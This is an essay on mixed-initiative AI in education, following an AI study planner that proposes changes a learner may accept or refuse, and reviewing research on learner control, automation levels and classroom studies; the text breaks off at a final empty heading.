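# AI that proposes and learners who decide: mixed-initiative design in education and other high-stakes settings

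## What it means for an AI system to propose and a learner to decide

In mixed-initiative interaction, a person and a computer system can each start an action or a topic, and control passes between them. Either may ask a question, warn of a problem or suggest a different approach. Designers have applied the idea to calendars, programming tools, rescue robots and teaching. In education, it includes systems that gather evidence about a learner and propose changes to the learner's plan, which the learner can accept, alter or refuse.

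Suppose a student has six weeks until a university entrance exam and eight hours a week to study. Based on the student's practice results, an AI study planner proposes moving two of those weekly hours from essay writing to algebra. The timetable changes only if the student agrees. If the student agrees and sticks to the change, twelve of the forty-eight remaining study hours will move to algebra.

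### From a geography tutor to a calendar assistant

The term "mixed-initiative" began in education. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace its first known use to Jaime Carbonell in 1970. At the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, Carbonell built SCHOLAR, a program that reviewed students' knowledge of South American geography. For most teaching programs of the time, a teacher typed in each question, the right and wrong answers to expect, and the branch to follow after each. In Naval Research Reviews (1971), Carbonell complained that such programs left the student "little or no initiative" and had no real initiative themselves.

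SCHOLAR stored its subject as a network of linked facts, which it used to generate questions and to answer ones that no teacher had anticipated. Both the program and the student could therefore ask questions, and the student could type a question or a command where the program expected an answer. SCHOLAR could handle "what", "where" and "when" questions but not "how" or "why". The student's freedom was also limited to the conversation, because a teacher still set the conditions for the session.

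Later tutors let students initiate more kinds of interaction. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis* (Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan, 1979) described GUIDON, which taught diagnosis through patient cases using the 450 rules of MYCIN, an expert system for infectious disease. A student could change the topic, ask for a hint or say that they already knew something. GUIDON could also show the evidence for a hypothesis, such as which findings pointed towards a bacterial infection and how strongly. It kept a learner model, which is a stored estimate of what a learner knows, wants and can do, though GUIDON's mainly covered what the student knew. The quality of such a model depends on the standard used to judge the learner. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a later chapter on the same project, acknowledges that MYCIN often asked for test results in an arbitrary order,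 so a student who followed a different order was not necessarily wrong.

By the 1990s, designers of office software faced a similar question. Some researchers wanted agents that would act for the user, while others wanted better tools for doing things by hand. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve principles for combining the two. His test case at Microsoft was LookOut, a program that read the email on the screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It weighed the likely benefit of helping against the harm of a wrong guess, then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

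Horvitz's first principle is that automation should offer something the user could not easily do by hand. The system should treat the user's goal as uncertain, offer help when the user can attend to it, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, and ask the user when it is unsure about something important. Because it will sometimes guess wrong, users need quick ways to start and stop it, and a bad guess should cause them little trouble. The system should also attempt less when it is less sure. For example, when LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week. Horvitz also wanted systems to let users refine results, behave courteously, remember recent exchanges and keep learning from what the user does.

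Most of this also applies to a study planner, with one exception. LookOut's user generally knows whether they want a meeting, so a "no" shows that the proposal was wrong. The student does not know whether algebra or essays would gain more marks, which is why a proposal might be useful. A refusal therefore shows what the student prefers, but not whether the proposal was right.

### Speaking first, leading the task and having the final say

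In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, Chu-Carroll and Brown distinguish dialogue initiative from task initiative. In their example, a student tells an adviser that they want to take a natural language processing course to meet a seminar requirement, and asks who teaches it. If the adviser just names the lecturer, the student keeps the initiative. If the adviser answers that the student lacks a prerequisite, the adviser has taken the dialogue initiative and now directs the discussion. If the adviser also suggests a different course, the adviser has taken the task initiative too, because they are now discussing the adviser's plan.

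Chu-Carroll and Brown labeled a little over a thousand turns of dialogue in which two parties planned rail freight. In about a quarter of the turns, one party led the conversation while the other led the planning. The distinction is not always clear, however. Three coders agreed only moderately on who led the task (a kappa score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat more on who led the conversation (0.69).

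Taking the initiative means only making the next move. Decision authority is the power to choose, veto or override in a given decision, and it attaches to particular actions. An adviser can suggest another course, but the student can ignore the suggestion, and presumably neither of them can waive the prerequisite. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, notes that one member may have permission to propose a step but not to approve it. When the planner raises algebra and suggests moving two hours, it holds both kinds of initiative but has no authority over the timetable. If the student replies that one hour would be better, the student has taken over the task initiative too.

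Jiang and Arkin use "mixed initiative" more narrowly, only for teams in which each member may step in and seize control from the other. By that standard, a planner that can only propose does not qualify. They require this power because a rescue robot's operator may be exhausted and far away, and waiting for permission could wreck the mission. Recent writing on AI assistants tends to give the system less power. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, describe mixed-initiative systems as ones that do not treat a good inference about the user as permission to act. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026), which deals with organising the information an AI works from, has the AI propose changes that the user may accept, reject, modify or override. Limiting the AI to proposals seems right for a study plan, since waiting a day for the student's answer does almost no harm.

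A person can have formal authority over a decision but little real control over it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* points out that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives appear can shape a decision without any right to approve it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) adds that an AI can gain influence by framing a problem or setting the criteria for success, even if its share of the work stays the same. Suppose the planner shows the student a poor algebra test but leaves out falling essay marks, or asks "algebra or essays?" when the student would have done better to practise whole papers against the clock. The student accepts freely, but the planner has made most of the decision. Approval is meaningful only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the system in practice.

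### Four ways to divide the work

Designers can divide initiative and authority in four broad ways, which look like this for the student:

| Arrangement | Example | Who raises the matter | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides | The planner moves two hours to algebra, and the student finds the new timetable on Monday. | System | System |
| The system recommends | The planner advises the student to choose more algebra over more essay practice. | System | Learner |
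| The system supplies evidence | The planner shows recent results and the reasons for and against a switch, and names no choice. | System | Learner |
| The system only answers when asked | The planner keeps quiet about algebra until the student asks how it is going. | Learner | Learner |

A proposal is more definite than a recommendation. It names a specific change, such as taking two hours a week away from essays, that takes effect only if the learner accepts it. It can also include evidence. Under shared control, the system narrows or orders the options and the learner picks among them. Some researchers argue that systems should give evidence without any recommendation, an approach known as evaluative AI.

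Learners are not necessarily better off on each lower row of the table. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) note in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* that help on request preserves autonomy but requires users to recognise that they need it. When a system only answers on request, a student who has misunderstood a whole topic in algebra may see no reason to ask about it.

Giving learners evidence without advice also has a drawback. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, uses a scale that runs from informing to shaping judgement to acting. People who came to learn about finance delegated little judgement to the AI, yet their conversations were more likely to break down. Keeping the decision does not make the material easier to understand, and a student given two columns of test results without advice has more to work out than one given a suggestion.

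The rows are also less distinct in practice. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compared workplaces where AI held different positions in the chain of decisions. Clinicians had the final say on diagnoses a system suggested, while other workers had to explain a system's decisions to customers. One participant said a decision-support tool's recommendation "becomes the starting point". A planner that only proposes can also set the starting point if the student stops making their own plans and waits for the next suggestion.

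### Why a learner differs from other users of advice

The student needs to become better at planning study, whereas someone who uses LookOut to book a meeting doesn't need to become better at finding dates in email. The next exam or the first term at university may come without a planner. Educational researchers call the skill the student needs self-regulated learning, which means planning, monitoring and adjusting one's own learning. Deciding how to spend two hours gives the student a little practice in all three, because they have to notice a weakness, judge how much it matters, give something up to work on it and later check whether the trade was worthwhile.

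The decision therefore produces a timetable and gives the student practice in making one. A student who taps "accept" on every proposal for six weeks may pass the exam but gain very little of that practice. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) warns that learners who rely heavily on capable systems may let those systems regulate their work and lose chances to learn to do it themselves, though it notes that the evidence is still accumulating. The paper's Agency Allocation Framework, a scheme for analysing who has authority over which decisions, therefore treats that authority as separate from both self-regulation and engagement. For example, a student may be busy and responsive but decide very little.

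With six weeks left, the student may care far more about getting into university than about becoming a better planner, and may knowingly and reasonably choose to be told what to do. The student still loses practice in planning, however. This loss is easy to miss because the screen records the same tap whether the student weighed the evidence and agreed or never read it. Finding out whether the student has learned anything requires an unaided test, which measures what a learner can do without AI help. For planning, that could mean asking the student to draw up next month's timetable alone.

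Designers can add friction (a deliberate step, delay or question that makes a person think before accepting a proposal), but this has a drawback too. For *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a design workshop with 18 students who used ChatGPT alongside a second AI that prompted them to reflect. They found a tension, because a system that decides when and how a student should reflect takes over part of the self-regulation it was meant to protect.

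Two more terms describe how a learner treats a proposal. Trust is an attitude, the learner's expectation that the system's output will serve their goals even though they cannot check everything behind it. Over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output when it is wrong and the learner's own judgement could have done better. If the planner mistakes a run of careless slips for ignorance of algebra, a student who remembers rushing that test but accepts the proposal anyway is over-relying, whereas a student with no way of spotting the mistake has had bad advice, which calls for a different remedy. Over-reliance does not require much trust, since a student who thinks the planner is mediocre may still accept its proposal late at night because accepting is less work than arguing.

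### What the student could lose

The planner proposes algebra partly because of a mastery estimate, which is the learner model's estimate of the probability that a learner has acquired a skill. If that estimate is too low, the student will spend up to twelve hours on things they can already do and too little time on essays, which they may need to write and get comments on every week. The proposal could also be wrong even if the estimate is accurate. The exam might give essays more marks, the degree the student wants might require a minimum essay score that isn't in the planner's data, or the student's algebra might be too weak to improve much in twelve hours. But if the planner is right, a student who refuses the proposal loses the marks that the extra algebra would have brought.

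A high-stakes decision is one whose errors are serious or hard to reverse, such as admission, choice of degree or treatment of a patient. Moving two hours in the first week is hardly high-stakes, because the student can move them back. The stakes rise as the weeks run out. A student who reviews the change after seven days and moves the hours back has lost two hours of essay practice, but without any review the loss reaches twelve hours, and the student may learn of it only from the exam result.

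## Deciding which choices belong to the learner

A study planner helps make several decisions: whether to move two hours to algebra, what the student is aiming for, which exercises fill the hours and whether a teacher sees the results. A student could reasonably insist on the final say about the goal and be happy to leave the exercises to the planner. Designers therefore do better to ask how much control the learner should have over each decision than over the planner as a whole.

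### Taking one decision at a time

Borchers and colleagues designed the Agency Allocation Framework, which has five steps, for deciding which choices belong to the learner. They want researchers to write down their answers before collecting or analysing data, much as psychologists register a study plan in advance. Their worked example is a learner getting stuck on a problem in a tutoring program.

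The analysis starts by naming the decision. In the tutoring program, it is what the learner does next: ask for a hint, try another step, wait for the program to step in, or give up. The learner could also ask a teacher, open a textbook or take a break, but the program can neither offer nor detect those. For the planner, the decision is whether to move two hours a week from essays to algebra, starting on Monday; "the study plan" would be too vague. Writing the decision down exposes the assumption that the week has only eight study hours. A student who could find two more would not have to give up any essay practice.

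The next question is which people and systems are involved and what each can do. Someone with a veto can block a change but cannot replace it with another, whereas someone who can override can replace a decision that another party has already made. The stuck learner clicks the hint button, but the program determines when hints are available and how many attempts the learner gets, and a school may also limit hints. With the planner, the student decides whether to move the two hours, but a teacher's essay deadline could rule that out this week, and the planner's developers have already decided what kinds of change it can propose.

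The third step is to describe the "choice architecture", meaning how the system arranges the options. If the tutoring program gives a hint by default after repeated errors, it steers learners towards accepting help, while a program that waits for a request leaves more of the decision to them. Borchers and colleagues want researchers to record the defaults, what the screen makes prominent, and whether the learner can refuse or delay. If the planner announced that the new timetable would start on Monday unless the student objected, the student could still refuse, but silence would count as agreement even if the student had been ill all weekend.

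The fourth step covers evidence and accountability: what information supports the decision, what nobody can observe, and who answers for mistakes. A tutoring program's logs may show that a learner asks for many hints. The learner might be clicking through them to reach the answer, using the support well, or responding to a program that pushes hints too hard. Borchers and colleagues ask researchers to state which readings are plausible, how to test them, and who would be responsible under each, rather than pick one. The planner has practice scores and times but no record of the algebra the student did on paper or the headache on the day of the bad test, so somebody must be able to correct the estimate, and somebody must be answerable if it stays wrong.

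Finally, the researcher chooses the period over which to judge consequences. Automatic hints may look like a success over a single problem, because learners make fewer errors and finish more often, but over a whole course those learners may get less practice in judging when they need help. The planner could be judged, for example, by whether algebra scores rise within a week, by the exam result after six weeks, or by whether the student can plan without it in their first term at university. Someone who looks only at the first week will tend to favour a planner that makes more of the decisions.

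The framework describes who has authority but not who should have it. Borchers and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address how power and inequality affect whose agency gets support. They illustrate it on a tutoring program without testing it, and they say researchers still need to check whether people who apply it to the same system agree. Two analysts could easily disagree, for example, about whether a default hint leaves the decision with the learner.

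### Busy learners and long menus

Researchers often judge a learner's agency from clicks, time on task and completion rates, which are easy to collect and help predict short-term results. Borchers and colleagues searched the papers of one conference on large-scale learning and found ten relevant studies, none of which measured agency as something distinct. The usual measures can make a busy learner who decides very little look in control. They can also miss a deliberate choice, because when a learner puts off an assignment for a good reason, the log records only inactivity.

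A learner can have a list of options without having authority. Some degree planners let students enter their goals and then compute a sequence of courses, but the program's logic still determines which trade-offs count and which routes never appear. Similarly, a study planner could offer five timetables that all cut essay practice. A student choosing among them would have less say over the plan than one who received a single proposal and could refuse it.

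For this reason Borchers and colleagues define agency by who can start, veto or override an action, and by who chooses among the options and with what information. They recommend "bounded agency", which means giving learners a limited number of decisions that they can understand, that make a real difference, and that they can reverse where possible. They limit the number because extra choices take effort and can hurt performance, especially for beginners.

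A definition based on authority also has a weakness, because a learner's sense of control may not match the powers the system gives them, as Borchers and colleagues note. A student who doesn't realise that "not now" is an acceptable answer has a veto but doesn't know they can use it. Designers therefore need to ask students what they think they can refuse, as well as check what the software allows.

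### What a single scale hides

An older approach places a whole system on a line from full human control to full machine control. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of work on remotely operated underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. At the fifth level, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person time to stop the action, and at the seventh it acts and reports afterwards. A planner that waits for the student's approval is at level five, and one that goes ahead on Monday unless the student objects is at level six.

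This distinction is useful for a single decision, but problems arise when one number has to describe a whole system. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by assigning separate levels of automation to gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. By that account, the planner is much less automated in selecting a decision, but it is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, so the student never sees most of the work that led to the proposal.

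In the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), Inge Molenaar, who studies AI in classrooms, adapts a six-level scale for self-driving cars to education. At level 0 the teacher has full control. At level 1 the technology offers information, such as a dashboard of pupils' progress. Level 2 includes Snappet, which can select problems for each pupil while the teacher monitors it. At level 3, Cognitive Tutor selects problems, gives feedback on each step and may alert the teacher when a pupil falls behind. Level 4 systems run a whole subject area with little supervision, and at level 5 the technology replaces the teacher. Molenaar warns that full automation may never be appropriate in education.

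All of this movement is between the teacher and the technology. Pupils might decide nothing at level 0, where a teacher sets every task. The chapter's example at level 4 is MathSpring, a maths tutor that guides learners in selecting their own goals, so a pupil could have more say there than in a classroom with no automation. *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a newer five-level scale, but it also describes how teachers and AI work together.

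Molenaar has also produced a scale that includes the learner. *FLoRA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a platform for supporting self-regulated learning, reproduces its four degrees. Under self-regulation, learners manage without the AI. Under shared regulation, the AI monitors and suggests changes, and the learner makes them, which fits the study planner. The AI makes small adjustments itself under co-regulation and extensive ones under AI regulation. Li and colleagues describe a good system as one that gradually hands control back to learners as they improve, yet they name fully autonomous AI regulation as the platform's ultimate aim. These two aims seem hard to reconcile for the same learner. Part of the problem may be that ranking the degrees on a scale encourages people to treat the top one as the goal.

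*Learner and Instructor Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (Wu, Tang and Ericson, 2025) describes four ways to divide control between students and software that helps them write code: the learner has full control, the learner decides with suggestions from the system, the system decides but the learner can override it, or the system has full control. The paper applies these separately to the type of help, such as a hint or a diagram, and to the amount. Among 172 students in an introductory course, those with more confidence in their computing ability tended to want more control over the amount of help, but the link was weak, with a correlation of −0.20 between confidence and preference for system control. Wu and colleagues found no such link for the type of help.

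An overall automation score would miss which choices the learner gets to make. One hypothetical planner sets the student's goal and lets the student pick every exercise, while another lets the student set the goal and picks every exercise itself. Both might count as half automated, but the first could send a student who wants to study history towards an engineering degree, even though the student chose every exercise.

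### What students and teachers want to control

A framework by Martina Vincoli, an education researcher, describes four kinds of control in a classroom that uses AI. Content control covers what to study and how much. Help and feedback control covers whether the learner asks for a hint or the system provides one unprompted. Orchestration control covers collaboration, such as who works with whom, and data control covers what information the system collects and who sees it. A student may feel quite differently about the two hours of algebra, which fall under content, than about the decision to show a teacher the failed algebra test, which falls under data.

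For *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do*, Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima interviewed 16 pupils at German secondary schools, with an average age of 14. Each pupil saw eight storyboards. For each kind of control, a pupil in the story had full control in one storyboard and the AI had it in another, and each had a good ending and a bad one. In one storyboard, a pupil chose easy homework and then either did or didn't get a test on the same topic.

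The pupils were most protective of their data. One said, "[The data] is what I am", and others expected constant monitoring to make them anxious about mistakes. They were much more willing to let a teacher or an AI choose their tasks. They disagreed about help. Some liked the idea of an AI tutor for every pupil, while others thought a person could better tell whether they had understood. They valued AI for organising group work but doubted that it could understand friendships. They wanted the teacher to have the final say on whatever the AI recommended.

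*Mind the Trust Gap* (Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 pupils with 15 teachers who had no known connection with them. The pupils appear to be the same ones Vincoli and colleagues studied, since the ages, the number of coded remarks (644) and one quotation match, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Vincoli and colleagues stress the pupils' willingness to hand over the choice of tasks, but Nagashima and colleagues report that many wanted the freedom to depart from the AI's choice, partly because it could misjudge them, although several doubted they would choose well. One 16-year-old wanted the option of easier tasks on days when they didn't feel like doing anything. The pupils probably had mixed feelings about letting the AI choose.

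Teachers largely shared that ambivalence about tasks. They thought choice would motivate pupils, but feared that some would practise only what they could already do. Teachers and pupils disagreed more sharply about data. Pupils were willing to let their own teacher see it, but they wanted to know what went to whom and to decide for themselves. Many teachers considered access part of their job. One pointed out that struggling pupils would be the most likely to refuse, leaving teachers with an overview of those who needed the least help. Another thought a pupil might feel less pressure if they did not know that the system was alerting the teacher, which is hard to reconcile with the pupils' wish for openness.

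Teachers also misjudged whom pupils trusted. Pupils said they trusted their teachers more than a computer, but several teachers had expected pupils to accept a computer's decision more readily, because pupils might suspect a teacher of hidden motives, for example when keeping pupils who dislike each other in separate groups. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that teachers who get this wrong might offer less help than pupils want. The study may have missed worries that only pupils had, because it compared pupils with teachers by pairing similar or opposing themes and discarded any pupil theme without a counterpart among the teachers.

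In Wu and colleagues' survey of programming students, 53% wanted to choose the type of help themselves with suggestions from the system, and another 23% wanted full control. Only 4% wanted the system to decide alone. But six of the ten instructors whom Wu and colleagues interviewed preferred the system to decide unless the student overrode it. Some instructors worried that too many choices would overwhelm students.

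None of those four models gives the teacher a role, since they divide control only between the learner and the AI. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, added one when they surveyed 50 educators and 90 students. Both groups' most popular choice was for the instructor to set a maximum level of help and the student to choose within it. Very few in either group wanted the system to control everything. But they differed on the kind of help they preferred, with 68% of students favoring direct answers and 62% of educators favoring hints or other indirect support.

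These studies record what people say they want, which may not be what helps them learn. The programming students were choosing how to get unstuck on code, so their answers may not apply to choosing a timetable or a degree.

### When a learner would rather not decide

If the student with the planner says, "Just tell me what to do," there is a good case for doing so. The student still exercises authority by handing over a decision, provided they can take it back. Deciding also takes time that could go into algebra, and four of the 15 learners whom Wu and colleagues interviewed did not want to make a choice every time they needed help. A student who hands over the choice because they know they would always pick the easy exercises may be showing good judgement.

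The interviews support delegation less than they seem to. Most pupils in Germany had not used AI learning systems in class, so they were reacting to drawings of something unfamiliar. Some doubts were also about other people. The 12-year-old who told Vincoli and colleagues that "a lot of students" would pick "the easier way" was predicting what classmates would do, and did not ask to hand over their own choices.

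Learners can also want to delegate a choice because they have had little practice making it, and delegating it prolongs that lack of practice. In Wu and colleagues' survey, students with less confidence tended to want less control over the amount of help they got. If some of them lack confidence because they have rarely had to judge what help they need, giving them less control won't make them better at judging. The correlation is too weak to support a rule for individual students, and it doesn't show causation. But it does mean that designers can't assume the students who ask for less control are the ones who can best do without it.

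Other people's interests matter too. The teacher who wanted data from struggling pupils had a reason beyond personal preference, because it is hard to help pupils without knowing who is stuck. That reason doesn't entitle the teacher to all the data, since a list of topics a pupil needs help with might serve the purpose without a record of every mistake. Neither the pupil's wish to keep data private nor the teacher's wish to see it is enough to decide the matter.

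One instructor told Wu and colleagues that a tool should adapt to how much choice each student wants, an idea they call "meta-control". The idea is attractive, but if the tool infers the student's wishes from behaviour, the tool still controls how much choice the student gets. It would be better to ask students what they want, and to ask again later. Vincoli and colleagues recommend such periodic checks because preferences may change as students gain experience.

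When a student wants to delegate a choice, the system should probably make it if a mistake would do little harm, the student can easily reverse the choice, and the system has the information it needs. Choosing tomorrow's algebra exercises meets all three conditions. A poor choice of degree, however, can do real harm and is hard to reverse, and practice results show almost nothing about what the student wants to do with their life.

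### Dividing the planner's decisions

For a student close to university age who uses the planner independently, the division might look like this:

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Student; the planner may point out a conflict with entry requirements | Student | Nobody else |
| Moving hours between subjects | Planner or student | Student | A teacher, but only for hours that set coursework needs |
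| Choosing exercises | Planner | Planner, for as long as the student allows it | Student, who can skip any exercise or take over the choice |
| Sharing data with a teacher | Teacher or student | Student, item by item | Student, who can stop sharing later |

The planner may comment on the goal because it might have information the student has missed, such as a minimum essay score for the degree. It should not lower the goal just because the student's chances look poor. Borchers and colleagues warn that systems built around predicted success may steer some learners towards "safer" routes and away from demanding material they would have valued.

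The student decides whether to move hours between subjects, even if they would happily leave that to the planner. This is the decision in which they weigh one subject against another, and it takes little time because it comes up about once a week. Exercises come up many times a day, so the student gives the planner standing permission to choose them instead of approving each one. That permission covers only exercises within the algebra hours. Filling those hours with geometry would change the plan, so the planner would need to propose it first.

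In a class of 12-year-olds, the teacher would need a larger role. The teacher might set the range of difficulty and let pupils choose within it, which is similar to what Ma and colleagues' respondents preferred for programming help. The teacher would also have a stronger claim to see results from classwork, but pupils could still control what happens to their practice at home.

The last row leaves out the planner's own access to data. The planner needs practice results to propose anything, and a student who withholds the essay marks will get proposals based on algebra alone. That is a legitimate choice, but the settings screen should explain its effect on proposals when the student turns sharing off. Otherwise the student may later read a confident proposal to cut essay practice without realising that the planner had no essay marks.

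## How much choice helps learning, and for whom

Under the division above, the student decides how many hours go to each subject and the planner picks the exercises. This respects the student's authority but will not necessarily help them learn more algebra. Researchers have compared learner control with system control since at least the early 1970s, mostly for small choices such as which word to study next or what kind of hint to get. None of the experiments below tested who should divide up a study week, so applying their results to the planner takes some guesswork.

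### Early comparisons of learner and computer control

Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, gave 120 Stanford undergraduates about two hours to learn 84 German nouns. On each trial, a student tried to translate one word and then saw the answer. A quarter of the students got words in random order, and another quarter chose their own, with advice to concentrate on words they did not know. For the other half, a computer chose each word using a model of memory in which a word is unknown, known temporarily or known permanently. It used the student's earlier answers to estimate which word was most likely to become known permanently if studied next. One version of the model treated all the words as equally hard, while the other used a separate estimate of each word's difficulty, based on an earlier group of students.

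A week later, students translated 38% of the words correctly if they had studied in random order, 54% if the simpler computer model had chosen what they studied, 58% if they had chosen for themselves, and 79% if the more detailed model had chosen. During the study session the ranking was reversed, because students who spent their time on words they didn't know made more mistakes. A planner designed to maximize correct answers during study would therefore have picked the method that taught the least.

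Atkinson's students chose about as well as a computer that treated every word alike. The computer did much better when it had data the students lacked on how hard each word had been for other people. A study planner may well have similar data on algebra exercises that thousands of students have tried, but it is much less likely to have data on whether a particular student should give up essay practice for algebra.

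Other experiments suggest that people choose reasonably well. Metcalfe and Kornell found that people who were free to divide their study time gave most of it to items of medium difficulty. When the experimenters set the times instead, people did best when those items got the most time. Salden, Paas and van Merriënboer (2006) expected computer-based air traffic control training to be more efficient when the program selected tasks by each trainee's measured efficiency than when it followed the trainee's preference, but the results did not support this.

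A program and a student can also share control. In *Selecting Learning Tasks* (Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer, 2008), a program picked out a few tasks and the student chose one. The experiment, with 55 health sciences students, separately varied whether students had this choice and whether the program matched the tasks to their competence and the mental load they reported. Matching made learning more efficient, meaning better results for less effort. Having the choice raised "task involvement", but this measure combines results with the effort students put into learning, so it does not show how much of the benefit would appear in an exam.

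In an experiment with 267 middle school students, Long and Aleven (2014, *Gamification of Joint Student/System Control over Problem Selection*) used an equation-solving tutor that chose the type of problem and let the student choose the individual problem. Students have generally learned about as much from tutors that share control this way as from tutors that choose everything.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Karich, Burns and Maki and a 2022 review by Hauk and Gröschner both found only modest gains in measured results from learner control, according to *AI Instructional Agent Improves Student's Perceived Learner Control and Learning Outcome* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Other research, however, suggests that students are more engaged and satisfied when they have choices. Learners who already know a lot or regulate their own study well tend to gain more, while less prepared learners can find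 the choices overwhelming. A small average gain could therefore include a large benefit for some students and harm to others.

### AI help in a physics course

In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in two five-week randomised trials at a high school in southwest China. The school banned smart devices in classrooms, so pupils handed in on paper the physics problems they had got wrong and received printed feedback, some of it written by AI. The paper reports 387 pupils in total, 121 in the first trial and 266 in the second, but some probably took part in both, because the second trial recruited from the whole year group that had supplied the first.

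The second trial compared two ways of asking for help. In the learner-controlled group, pupils named a problem or topic and said whether they wanted a hint, an explanation of the concept or more practice. Pupils who made no clear request got no useful feedback. In the shared-control group, pupils only named the problem, and the software chose the type of help. A control group received a notebook with no physics material.

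The table shows each arm's effect relative to the control group, in standard deviations, with pupils divided into thirds by their previous exam score. "Self-direction" is the part of the autonomy questionnaire on how pupils manage their own study. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Previous exam score | Exam score: learner control | Exam score: shared control | Self-direction: learner control | Self-direction: shared control |
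|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | +0.38* | +0.31 | −0.33 | +0.18 |
| Middle third | −0.03 | +0.11 | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| Bottom third | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.55* | −0.10 |

Learner-controlled help raised exam scores in the top third (d = 0.378) and had no detectable effect on scores in the other two. In the bottom third, it lowered the overall autonomy score on the questionnaire by 0.383, and the drop came from self-direction. Shared control had no significant effect on exam scores or autonomy in any third.

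The trial does not show that high achievers need full control. In the top third, the estimate for shared control was only 0.07 lower than the estimate for full control, and both are uncertain by much more than that. Dai and colleagues report no test of one arm against the other. It is also unclear whether learner control left the top third's autonomy intact, since their self-direction fell by 0.33, a sizeable though not statistically significant drop.

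The shared-control arm was also a weak version of shared control. According to the paper's formula, the software based the type of help on how often and how recently a pupil had asked for it, without measuring what the pupil knew. For pupils with the highest scores on that formula, it chose at random between an explanation and a practice problem. Some pupils said they did not know how to use the feedback because they did not know what kind they would get. A system that told pupils what they would get and why might have done better.

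Low achievers made little use of their freedom. About half the pupils in each arm never used the system, and the bottom third made an average of only 4.4 requests. Researchers asked six pupils from the lower two thirds how much of the feedback they had worked through, and five said they had only glanced at it or read the problems without trying them. Such limited use could explain why low achievers' scores did not rise, but it makes the fall in their autonomy harder to explain. Having to organise their own help may have made some of them notice how badly they did it, which would lower their questionnaire ratings without any loss of skill.

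In the first trial, pupils had much less choice. The software gave them each problem they had got wrong again after two days and once more after seven. One group got AI hints that pointed towards a solution without giving it, followed by the workbook's answers, while another group got only the workbook's answers. Dai and colleagues call this compulsory use, but in describing the procedure they write that they encouraged pupils to use the material voluntarily.

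The bottom third gained 0.673 standard deviations with the hints and 0.743 without them, though the second figure just missed significance. Since the gains were similar, these pupils probably benefited from redoing work they had got wrong, with or without AI help. The top third made no significant gain in the exam and reported less self-regulated learning, by 0.477 with the hints and 0.973 without.

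Dai and colleagues recommend more compulsory support for low achievers and more freedom for high achievers. That fits the earlier reviews, but the evidence for it is thin. Compulsory and optional help were tested in separate trials with different questionnaires, so no pupil was randomly assigned to one rather than the other. The groups were also small. In the bottom third of the first trial, 13 pupils got the hints and 10 were in the control group. The second trial made six comparisons of exam scores by third, and even if the help had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be roughly one in four. The recommendation is a reasonable guess, but schools should not use it to sort pupils.

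### Choosing the wrong things to practise

Learners can also waste time by practising what they already know. In *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated learners based on data from 261 students who had used maths tutors. In each simulation, 1,000 learners worked on equations or graphs until the tutor classed every skill as mastered. After each problem, the learner picked a skill and the tutor found a problem that used it. Learners followed one of eight strategies, such as working on their weakest skill, alternating between skills or picking at random.

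Seven of the eight strategies wasted little practice, with learners practising skills they had already mastered an average of 1.7 times in equations and 3.2 times in graphs. Picking at random was among these seven, so what most learners choose may not matter much when the set of exercises is well built. Working on the weakest skill was slightly better than most strategies in equations, with 1.3 such repeats.

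The exception was a cautious strategy, in which the learner picks the skill whose mastery estimate would fall least if the next problem went badly. It wasted about 30 practice opportunities in equations and 29 in graphs. The estimate falls least for skills the learner has already practised heavily, so the cautious learner keeps returning to them. A student who keeps practising quadratics because they always get them right behaves similarly.

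Noh and colleagues then limited what learners could choose. When the tutor offered only skills just short of mastery, the cautious learners' wasted practice fell to 1.8 in equations and 3.2 in graphs, about the same as everyone else's. Offering only skills far from mastery helped less, reducing it to 12.9 and 14.5. Both limits removed mastered skills from the options, so some reduction was expected. Leaving the choice of skill open but favouring harder problems within the chosen skill reduced wasted practice in equations to 2.0. The limits made little difference to most learners who already chose efficiently, so a designer can reserve them for those who don't.

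Simulated learners cannot get bored or resent a shorter menu. Each one kept to a single strategy, whereas real students often change theirs when it isn't working. They also never quit before mastering everything, so the simulation could not show whether a few easy successes might keep an anxious student going. The simulation counts all practice after mastery as waste, although the mastery estimate may be wrong and some repetition may help a student remember. Noh and colleagues cite evidence that some real learners are this cautious, but the simulation does not show how many.

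### More exercises, same scores

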